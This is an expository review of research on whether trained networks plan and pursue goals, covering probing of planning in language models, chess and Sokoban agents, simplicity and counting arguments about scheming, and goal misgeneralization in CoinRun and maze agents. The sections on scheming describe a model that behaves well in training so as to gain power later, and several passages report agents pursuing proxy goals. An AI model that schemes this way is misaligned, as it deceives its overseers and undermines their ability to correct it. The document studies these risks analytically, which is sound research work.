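Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme at the end of a line and the words leading up to it. In the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found that a representation of the rhyme often formed early but seldom shaped the rest of the line.

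*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why finding such a representation is not enough. In the largest Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, before the second line began. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of this effect. The same replacement did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so they could rhyme without using the information stored at the line break.

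*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving towards a goal in a grid. Probes recovered a rough map and plans several moves long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with them. But probes alone cannot show that the model used the map or the plans to choose its moves.

### Comparing networks that mix both kinds

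The networks studied so far are hard to classify as either goal-directed or heuristic. Leela combines look-ahead with a preference for safety that can override it, and Qwen-3 uses planning features far more when producing "an" than when producing "a". A more useful question is how much a network's choices on a particular set of inputs depend on planning. Researchers can measure this by disrupting the plan and counting how many choices change.

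Networks that combine planning with heuristics make it harder to compare the simplicity of goal-directed and heuristic solutions. The LLC, local volume, compressed size and weight norm usually describe a whole network. If one chess network had a higher LLC than another, the cause could be its look-ahead, a heuristic that favors safe moves or something else. A fair test would compare networks that have the same loss and similar heuristics but differ mainly in how much they depend on planning. The experiments on Sokoban, chess and language models identify mechanisms, but they do not provide networks matched in this way.

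If two networks give identical answers on the training data, a behavioural measure can distinguish them only by what they do on other inputs. If a researcher labels a network "goal-directed" because it still reaches the target in new mazes, the claim that goal-directed networks generalize better to new mazes is true by definition.

Internal evidence avoids this circularity, but so far researchers have had to know what a plan would look like before they could find it. They could look for future moves at particular squares in Sokoban and chess, and for a rhyme in couplets. A goal such as gaining a user's approval has no obvious square or word to examine.

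## Whether goal-directed solutions are simpler

A planner can have a short description and still behave in complicated ways, because it works out each move when it needs one. Hubinger and colleagues argue from this that training might produce goal-directed networks even if nobody intends it to. They treat a network that searches for good actions as a compressed version of its policy, the rule that gives an action for every situation. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

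1. Among solutions that do equally well, training favours simple ones.
2. On complex tasks, a search procedure plus a goal takes fewer bits to describe than any other solution that acts as well.
3. A solution with a short description also takes up little of a network's weights.
4. The network has enough computation to run the search.

Their simplest example is a network that receives a maze and must output a path through it. At two bits per move, a list of the 1,000 moves that solve one maze takes 2,000 bits. A general path-finding program of 1,000 bits (an invented figure) would be shorter than the list for any path of more than 500 moves. Training on a single maze with a long path could then produce a network that solves every maze.

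Hubinger and colleagues don't expect goal-directed solutions to be simpler on every task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so searching would add nothing, and random noise has no pattern to compress.

### Whether training favours simple solutions

Good evidence from small networks supports the premise that training favours simple solutions. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias towards simplicity in random networks and used it to predict the complexity of trained ones. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives another reason to expect this bias. A network that uses fewer parameters on one part of its task has more left for the rest, so it can reach a lower loss overall.

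The premise is empty if "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith gives the example of a murder in a town with a thousand suspects. "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" in the sense that it has a higher prior probability. By that standard, whatever training tends to produce is simple by definition, so we can't use simplicity to predict it. The premise needs a separate measure of simplicity, such as program length, and we have already seen that these measures can conflict.

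Evolution may favour compression more strongly than gradient descent does. This matters because humans are the usual example of goal-directed systems produced by a selection process. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, far too few to specify each of the brain's connections. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so no such bottleneck forces a network to use a compact design.

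### Search and its rivals on a grid

Suppose an agent has to reach a target on an open 10 by 10 grid. The agent and the target can each be in any of 100 cells, so a table with a move for every combination has 10,000 entries. With four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, and the whole table takes 20,000 bits. A search program that tries out routes and keeps the shortest might take 1,000 bits. The coordinate rule from the last section, which matches the columns and then the rows, might take only 200 bits, so the shortest of the three solutions does no searching.

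If the grid has walls, the coordinate rule needs exceptions for the cases where the agent would get stuck behind them. Each exception takes about 15 bits, enough to name one of the 10,000 combinations and give the right move. If the walls never move, the search program needs a map, which takes 180 bits (one for each pair of neighbouring cells). Even with the map, the search program is shorter once the rule needs more than 64 exceptions. If the walls change every time and the agent can see them, the search program doesn't need to store a map, while the table would need 10,000 entries for each of 2¹⁸⁰ possible layouts.

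| Grid | Table of moves | Coordinate rule | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 20,000 bits | 200 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Fixed walls | 20,000 bits | 200 bits, plus 15 per exception | 1,180 bits |
| Walls that change | 20,000 bits per layout | Fails on many layouts | 1,000 bits |

The two program lengths are invented, and the table is not the only alternative to search. To be the simplest solution, search has to be shorter than every rule that works without it, and the shortest such rule may be hard to find. Exceptions near the same wall could share one instruction, such as "go round by the gap". In many mazes, an agent can reach the exit by following one wall, a rule that takes very few bits, although the route may be long. Search has the clearest advantage when layouts vary widely and the route must be short.

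The full description of a planner also includes whatever it uses to predict and evaluate outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues cite chess and Go as games where a single high-level strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works from every position. But a search from most chess positions can't reach the end of the game, so the program needs a way to judge unfinished positions. The engines they have in mind use a large network trained to do this, so the heuristics take longer to describe than the short search procedure that relies on them.

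Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) raise a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quoting Beren Millidge's point that a system able to pursue any goal must keep information that its current goal doesn't require, and must give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. For instance, if the target on the open grid is always in the top-left corner, the agent can go up and left without representing a target at all. General search machinery is worth the added complexity only if the training tasks vary enough to need it.

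Nobody has measured the shortest description of a planner and of an equally good set of heuristics on a task where planning helps. The case that goal-directed solutions are simpler rests on examples like these.

### Whether short programs need few weights

A short program can need many weights, because it can repeat one instruction any number of times, and some networks need new weights for each repetition. Suppose one round of a search takes 1,000 weights, and the search needs 99 rounds. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can run all 99 rounds with 1,000 weights. An ordinary layered network has separate weights in each layer, so it needs 99,000 for the same search, even though the program is the same length.

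Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses for it. He prefers to count parameters, since they are a resource that training has to allocate. Counting them also avoids choosing a programming language, a choice that can change which of two programs is shorter.

Code length did not reliably predict how easily ReLU networks learn modular addition or how Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers handled classification. Nobody has made even this kind of comparison between code and weights for search.

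### Whether a network can afford to search

Description length doesn't measure running time, and a short program can take a long time to run. Suppose walls on the 10 by 10 grid force the agent to walk along every row in turn, so the longest route has 99 moves. A simple search spreads outwards from the target by one cell per round and needs 99 rounds to reach the far end. If each layer of a network performs one round, a network with 15 layers can find routes of up to 15 moves. Another method computes the distances between all pairs of cells and doubles the route length it covers in each round. It needs only seven rounds, but each takes a million additions.

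A network with a fixed amount of computation may therefore do better if it uses that computation on good heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, though they expect a penalty on description length to favour search. They expect a penalty on running time to disfavour search, because training can do the searching in advance and store the results as heuristics. They conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be an optimizer. They also note that developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which again favours heuristics.

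Evan Hubinger's essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that fast solutions always avoid search. A table of answers takes little computation if there are few problems, but the amount grows with every problem added. A learning algorithm takes about the same amount of computation for each new problem, so with enough problems it takes less than the table. One reader replied that a program could contain good heuristics for each type of problem and a quick test for choosing between them, which would be faster than learning anything. Hubinger responded with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine anything faster than moving downhill step by step. The essay assumes that such tasks exist and does not prove that search is the fastest way to solve them.

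Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more likely in networks that can save intermediate results and return to them, since these networks have more time to finish a computation. The Sokoban agent fits this expectation, because its plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made it stand still before its first move. Together with the chess results, this shows that trained networks can have enough computation to do some planning, but not that planning took fewer weights than heuristics that would have played equally well.

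### Whether training can build a search in steps

A simple solution may still be hard for gradient descent to find. Small steps lead to a search procedure only if each part of it reduces the loss before the rest is in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. They suspect that an optimizer might bring no benefit until a large portion of its algorithm is in place.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) compares two hypothetical solutions that have the same complexity and reach the same loss. One consists of two circuits, each of which needs ten parameters to be right and lowers the loss by itself. The other is a single circuit of 20 parameters that is useless until it is complete. If each parameter had a one-in-ten chance of being right, guessing the two small circuits separately would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ attempts, and guessing the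 large one about 10²⁰. The essay concludes that training tends to produce combinations of shallow circuits and heuristics, even when a simpler solution exists that can't be divided in this way.

The essay's experiment used images that contained both a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which gave the label. The network learned to use both at similar rates. After it learns one, learning the other still reduces the loss. If a circuit classifies 90% of images correctly with certainty and assigns equal probability to ten classes on the rest, its average loss is 0.23. Adding a second circuit that fails on an unrelated 10% leaves only 1% of images that neither can classify, which cuts the loss to 0.023. The result depends on the two clues being about equally hard to learn. When Teney and colleagues paired digits with photographs, ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits.

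This is evidence that training accumulates redundant circuits, but neither circuit was a planner. In a second experiment, on modular addition, circuits often formed in pairs or threes, which a strict one-at-a-time account doesn't predict.

Search can sometimes be built up gradually too. Looking one move ahead is better than not looking ahead, and looking two ahead is often better still. The mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues found in a Sokoban network extends routes one square at a time, so even a partial version could help with short routes. The essay also acknowledges that later circuits could use the outputs of earlier ones, eventually forming a long chain of steps. Gradient descent therefore has serious trouble reaching search only where a partial search is useless.

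### The cost of specifying a goal

A planner needs a goal, and some goals may take more bits to specify than others. This is the basis of a simplicity argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to help it gain power later. Many goals could give a model a reason to scheme, so training could select whichever is simplest. A model that does what its designers want needs one particular goal, which may be complicated.

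Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves only a tiny fraction of a model's parameters. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a capable model has to understand honesty whatever its goal is. The goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters compared with a typical one, or one part in 20 billion.

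Comparing the saving with the model's total parameter count may be the wrong way to judge its size. If training found solutions with probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is the description length in bits, a saving of 50 bits would multiply the odds by about 10¹⁵, whatever the model's size. Carlsmith does not assume training works this way, and such a strong penalty did not fit Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how strongly training penalizes each extra bit, which nobody has measured for goals.

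Scheming may also take additional parameters that the argument leaves out, because a schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop. Carlsmith also thinks a very strong preference for simple goals would have implausible consequences. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with that goal instead. If goals that were prominent during training are easier to learn, the intended goal is easier to learn too, since training makes it prominent.

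### Counting goals

A different argument for expecting scheming is based on the number of goals that could lead to it. More goals are compatible with scheming than with doing what the designers want, so, other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. More than 10^430,000,000 functions fit those problems, and almost all of them give wrong answers everywhere else, yet such networks do generalize. Networks can also learn functions that don't generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test with two possible answers, where ordinary training reached 98.5%.

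Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Choosing two random points on the circumference gives one third. Choosing a random point along a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives one half. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives one quarter. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Similarly, the share of schemers could depend on whether one counts goals, functions or parameter settings.

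Defenders of the counting argument respond that the count should be weighted. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complex ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. This is the volume hypothesis again. It keeps counting viable as a method, but a long list of possible goals then matters only if the networks that pursue them occupy a large share of parameter space, and nobody has estimated that share. Another reader asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights.

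Another reply is that leaving a goal unspecified is simple. The instruction "pursue whatever is written here" is shorter than one that also names the goal, and whatever random content was already there would become the goal. This argument assumes that the network stores its goal in a separate place. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a design, and think that what we call an AI's goal is usually a summary of many learned habits.

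They also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that a network that overfits can output a constant on every new input, which is simpler than giving correct answers, so training should favor overfitting. This parody is weaker than the one about counting, because the overfitting network still has to store the answers to its training problems. Storing 992 sums at about 14 bits each takes roughly 14,000 bits, much more than a program for addition takes. A schemer doesn't need to store the right answers, because it can work them out by a general method.

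The evidence that networks generalize therefore refutes an argument based on naively counting goals, but it doesn't settle whether a scheming solution would be simple. Belrose and Pope point to two known biases relevant to that question. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in training. Deep networks also behave partly like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning harder to learn. Belrose and Pope mention these biases only briefly and do not test them on scheming.

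### An agent that learns to seek cheese

Researchers have tested some premises of the compression argument. They have measured the bias towards simplicity in small networks and shown that some networks can run a limited search, but they have not compared the description length or weights of a planner with those of an equally good heuristic solution. The nearest direct measurement is in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC) of an agent as it moves from a crude policy to one that depends on the position of a target.

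The agent is a mouse on an open 11 by 11 grid, and its network has 15 convolutional layers. The mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and each extra step multiplies the reward by 0.98. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the other 60%. Elliott and colleagues trained 25 agents with different seeds. Most agents went through three phases, with fairly sudden transitions.

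Regret is the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible average. Elliott and colleagues plot regret without listing values, but the game's rules are simple enough to calculate it for a mouse that follows each phase's policy exactly. The best policy earns about 0.86 on average. A mouse that heads for the corner and eats the cheese only if it lies on the way earns about 0.49.

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC (standard deviation) | Regret of the ideal policy |
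|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 (5.7) | More than 0.37 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 (47.0) | About 0.37 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) | 0 |

The estimated LLC rose at each phase change while the regret fell. The weight norm increased throughout training, without distinct steps at the phase changes. Within the last phase, the estimated LLC gradually declined although the policy hardly changed, which suggests that the network came to represent the same behaviour more simply.

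The policy that tracks the cheese has the highest LLC, but the phases have unequal regret, so the agents were trading simplicity for performance. The compression argument is about solutions that perform equally well, so this result doesn't directly test its claim that goal-directed solutions are simpler. A cheese-seeking policy also doesn't need to search, because the coordinate rule always works on an open grid. The comparison shows that a policy that uses the cheese's position has a higher LLC than one that mostly ignores it, but leaves open whether planning is more complex than using heuristics.

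Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret. With the values in the table, the formula predicts that cheese-seeking should become preferred over corner-seeking after about 4,600 episodes. In the run they present in detail, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, each based on at least 9,600 episodes, or more than 19 million in all. Giving rewards less weight in the formula would delay the predicted switch, but the weight would have to be about 2,000 times smaller to account for the delay. The delay therefore seems to be due more to the time gradient descent took to find the better policy than to a preference for the simpler one. Elliott and colleagues present their prediction as qualitative and say that the relation between SGD and the posterior is still an open problem.

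They also made the fairer comparison, using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where heading for the corner and heading for the cheese both have zero regret. They estimated the LLC again on these episodes for agents trained on mixed positions. The estimate often jumped or changed direction when an agent switched from one policy to the other. But the estimates varied too much, both within and between runs, to show which policy has the lower LLC.

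Training shows a preference in this case. Agents trained only with cheese in the corner learn to go to the corner, and they still go there when the cheese is moved. This is consistent with the corner policy being simpler, but it would also happen if that policy were just easier for gradient descent to reach. Testing the compression argument would require mazes with changing walls, where simple rules fail, and two sets of agents with equal regret, one that depends on planning and one that doesn't.

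## Whether goal-directed solutions generalize better

Elliott and colleagues' corner-seeking mouse still crosses the grid efficiently after the cheese moves, but it goes to the wrong place. "Generalizes better" can therefore mean three different things:

- lower error on new data from the same source as the training data
- continued competence when the setting changes
- pursuit of the intended goal when the setting changes

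PAC-Bayes bounds usually cover only generalization to new data from the training distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail outside that distribution. An agent has a capability failure if it stops doing anything useful in a new setting, and goal misgeneralization if it still acts competently but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on.

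Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the behaviour earn low reward and that Orseau and colleagues' method attribute it to an agent. They checked the definition on scripted paths through a 20 by 20 grid. Paths to the goal's old position took 14.1 nats to describe as an agent's and 30 as a device's, so they counted as goal-directed even though they missed the goal. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route took 72 nats to describe as an agent's and 69 as a device's, so they counted as a device's.

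This definition depends only on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can misgeneralize without any internal search, and that their experiments don't show that their agents perform one. "Move right" could be a goal that the network represents or just a habit.

### Agents that miss the coin

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

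They then trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had randomly placed coins. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and larger shares reduced it further, though they plot the rates without listing exact figures. Even agents trained without any moved coins missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, suggests that a standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, so it may not show that the agent was pursuing the coin.

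Varying the coin's position over a limited range can also help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. This approach worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with cheese always in the upper right corner, and it still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a larger region around the corner improved results, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

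In another maze, the agent trained on a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. This matches the preference for colour over shape that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

The proxy can also be a step towards the reward. In one game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which they needed keys to open. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

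One network can contain two conflicting proxies. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. Anyone using the critic's estimates to predict where the agent was going would therefore have been wrong.

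### Training on the levels where goals conflict

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a corner-seeking agent scores 0 in those levels and a perfect 1 in the rest. Its average return is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could stop at this agent. Their theorem shows only that such a policy exists among the nearly optimal ones. It doesn't model inductive bias, so it can't be used to predict how often training will find that policy.

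Elliott and colleagues' theory gives another reason to expect the simpler policy. When informative levels are rarer, pursuing the wrong goal leads to less regret, so training can favor a simpler policy for longer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead. The corner-seeking agent has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret is 1 on the levels where it fails. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. In theory, this works however the mixture of levels changes. A policy that sees the whole level could be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels.

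They tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of levels where the proxy and the true goal conflict. Ordinary training misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the regret-based methods were already robust at 1%. The strongest method edits existing levels to make new ones and calculates the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

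The best possible return can rarely be calculated exactly in real tasks. A more practical method estimates it from the highest return the agent has achieved on a level. In the keys-and-chests world, the agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so its estimated regret was small and the adversary passed over these important levels. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

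The adversary can find levels that separate the goals only if the training levels include some or its edits can create them. The method also needs a correct reward on those levels. It therefore prevents misgeneralization by making the wrong goal score worse in training, as placing coins randomly does. It does not show which goal training picks when both score equally well.

*CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without being told its reward there, and pursued the coin correctly. But it did see levels where the coin was not at the end.

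### What a competent agent must know

One reason to expect goal-directed agents to stay competent is that they might carry a model of how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result. An agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain such a model, whatever its architecture or training. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other
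- the agent sees the whole state and receives its goal as an input
- for every goal made of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.092 for goals with up to 101 sub-goals, and 0.0092 for goals with up to 10,001. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

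The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent has to return to the same state 100 times and take the same action each time. It must choose whether to aim for a given outcome to follow the action at most r times or more than r times. If the true probability of that outcome is 0.3, an optimal agent aims for "more than r" when r is 29 or lower and "at most r" when r is 30 or higher. The switch at 30 shows that the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

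Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state.

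The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover the CoinRun agents, which learned from a single reward and took no goal as input.

For agents that do meet the conditions, the theorem shows that competence implies a model of the environment. It doesn't show that training will produce a competent agent, or that an agent with a model will use it to plan. A table that listed a planner's choice for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without planning. A model also predicts only what actions do, so two agents could share a perfect model of CoinRun while one pursues the coin and the other the wall.

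The theorem also concerns new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, because an agent must know which variables cause which. A model that captures only how two variables change together may be enough to reach any goal in the original environment, but it can't predict what would happen if something altered one of them.

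### Planning networks on harder puzzles

Evidence about changed settings comes from Sokoban. Bush and colleagues studied a network with a design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It keeps a memory between moves and runs its three layers three times per move. Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before their first move. On levels harder than those in training, waiting raised the success rate by about 5%, but it did not help a plain LSTM.

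Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a gain of 4.7% from making the network wait for six steps. In the levels where waiting made the difference, the network without the wait pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. It had also learned to give itself more time by walking in circles near the start of a level, and forcing it to wait removed about 75% of these cycles.

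Bush and colleagues compared checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training. The gain from waiting correlated strongly with how well probes could read the network's plans. Both could rise simply because the network was improving, but the correlation and the experiments that steered the network by changing its plans are together good evidence that planning produces the gain.

Guez and colleagues also took networks trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. The success rate fell by 3.5% for the full network and by 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move. Earlier researchers had reported a fall of 34% for an agent with an explicit model of the game, so having a model did not guarantee that an agent could cope with more boxes.

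To test their network on larger puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace its output stage, which accepts only 10 by 10 grids. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions (13%), compared with 221 of 486 levels from the same collections that fitted the original size (45%). It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on all larger ones. The team did not test a non-planning network on these levels.

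The paper's closest comparison of this kind is with a ResNet, which has no memory between moves and so can't use extra thinking time. After two billion training steps, the planning network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of harder ones, while the ResNet solved 97.9% and 59.4%. But the planning network was already better at the ordinary levels. The paper's results from earlier in training allow a fairer comparison, between networks that did equally well on ordinary levels.

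| Ordinary levels solved by both | Harder levels, planning network | Harder levels, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | 47.9% (after 100 million steps) | 50.0% (after 1 billion steps) |
| 97.9% | 66.6% (after 500 million steps) | 59.4% (after 2 billion steps) |

The planning network is slightly behind in the first row and clearly ahead in the second. Matching the networks therefore removes most of the 17-point gap at the end of training, although the planning network keeps some advantage at the higher skill level.

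Both networks in this comparison plan, so it still doesn't compare planning with not planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the ResNet also represents future box movements and uses them to act. Only one of the two networks can improve its plan over several moves. The smaller recurrent network also plans, but it does worse than the ResNet.

Pushing boxes onto targets earns the reward in every level, so these puzzles can't distinguish an agent that pursues the intended goal from one that pursues a proxy. The results support the claim that better planning helps an agent stay competent on harder puzzles, but they don't show whether a planner is more likely to pursue the goal its designer wanted.

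### Predicting the goal from the training data

Nobody has yet shown that a measure taken only on the training data can predict which goal an agent will pursue elsewhere. People have sometimes guessed correctly, as Matthew Barnett did when he suggested the keys-and-chests task in 2019, before Langosco and colleagues ran it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or bring more frequent rewards, but they didn't use measurements of either property to make predictions.

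Elliott and colleagues' LLC estimates varied too much to rank the corner policy and the cheese policy on levels where both are optimal. The most encouraging result comes from the bracket task, where Wang and Murfet used measurements on training strings to change which rule networks learned. But they had to know which rule each network followed before they could choose the strings, and neither rule is a goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly tries to predict how an agent's goals will generalise, using its training history and how it or similar agents behave in familiar settings.

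A proper test would need many pairs of goals that earn the same return in training, such as the coin and the far wall, or yellow objects and lines. For each pair, researchers would first train one agent on each goal, using levels where the goals conflict. They would then train both agents on the ambiguous levels until their returns matched, and discard any agent that had changed its goal. Using only the ambiguous levels, they would measure each agent's LLC, local volume, weight norm and compressed size, and use each measure to predict which goal new agents would learn. Finally, they would train new agents from scratch on the ambiguous levels and test which goal they pursued on levels where the goals conflict.

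With 20 pairs, random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A useful measure should also beat a simple baseline, such as predicting the goal that agents learn faster when only that goal is rewarded.

To test whether planning itself helps, researchers would have to divide the agents again, into those that depend on planning and those that don't. They would match all four groups on training return, then score competence and choice of goal separately in changed levels. If planning improves only competence, planners that learned the wrong goal should reach that goal more reliably than heuristic agents do, but they should not reach the intended goal any more often.
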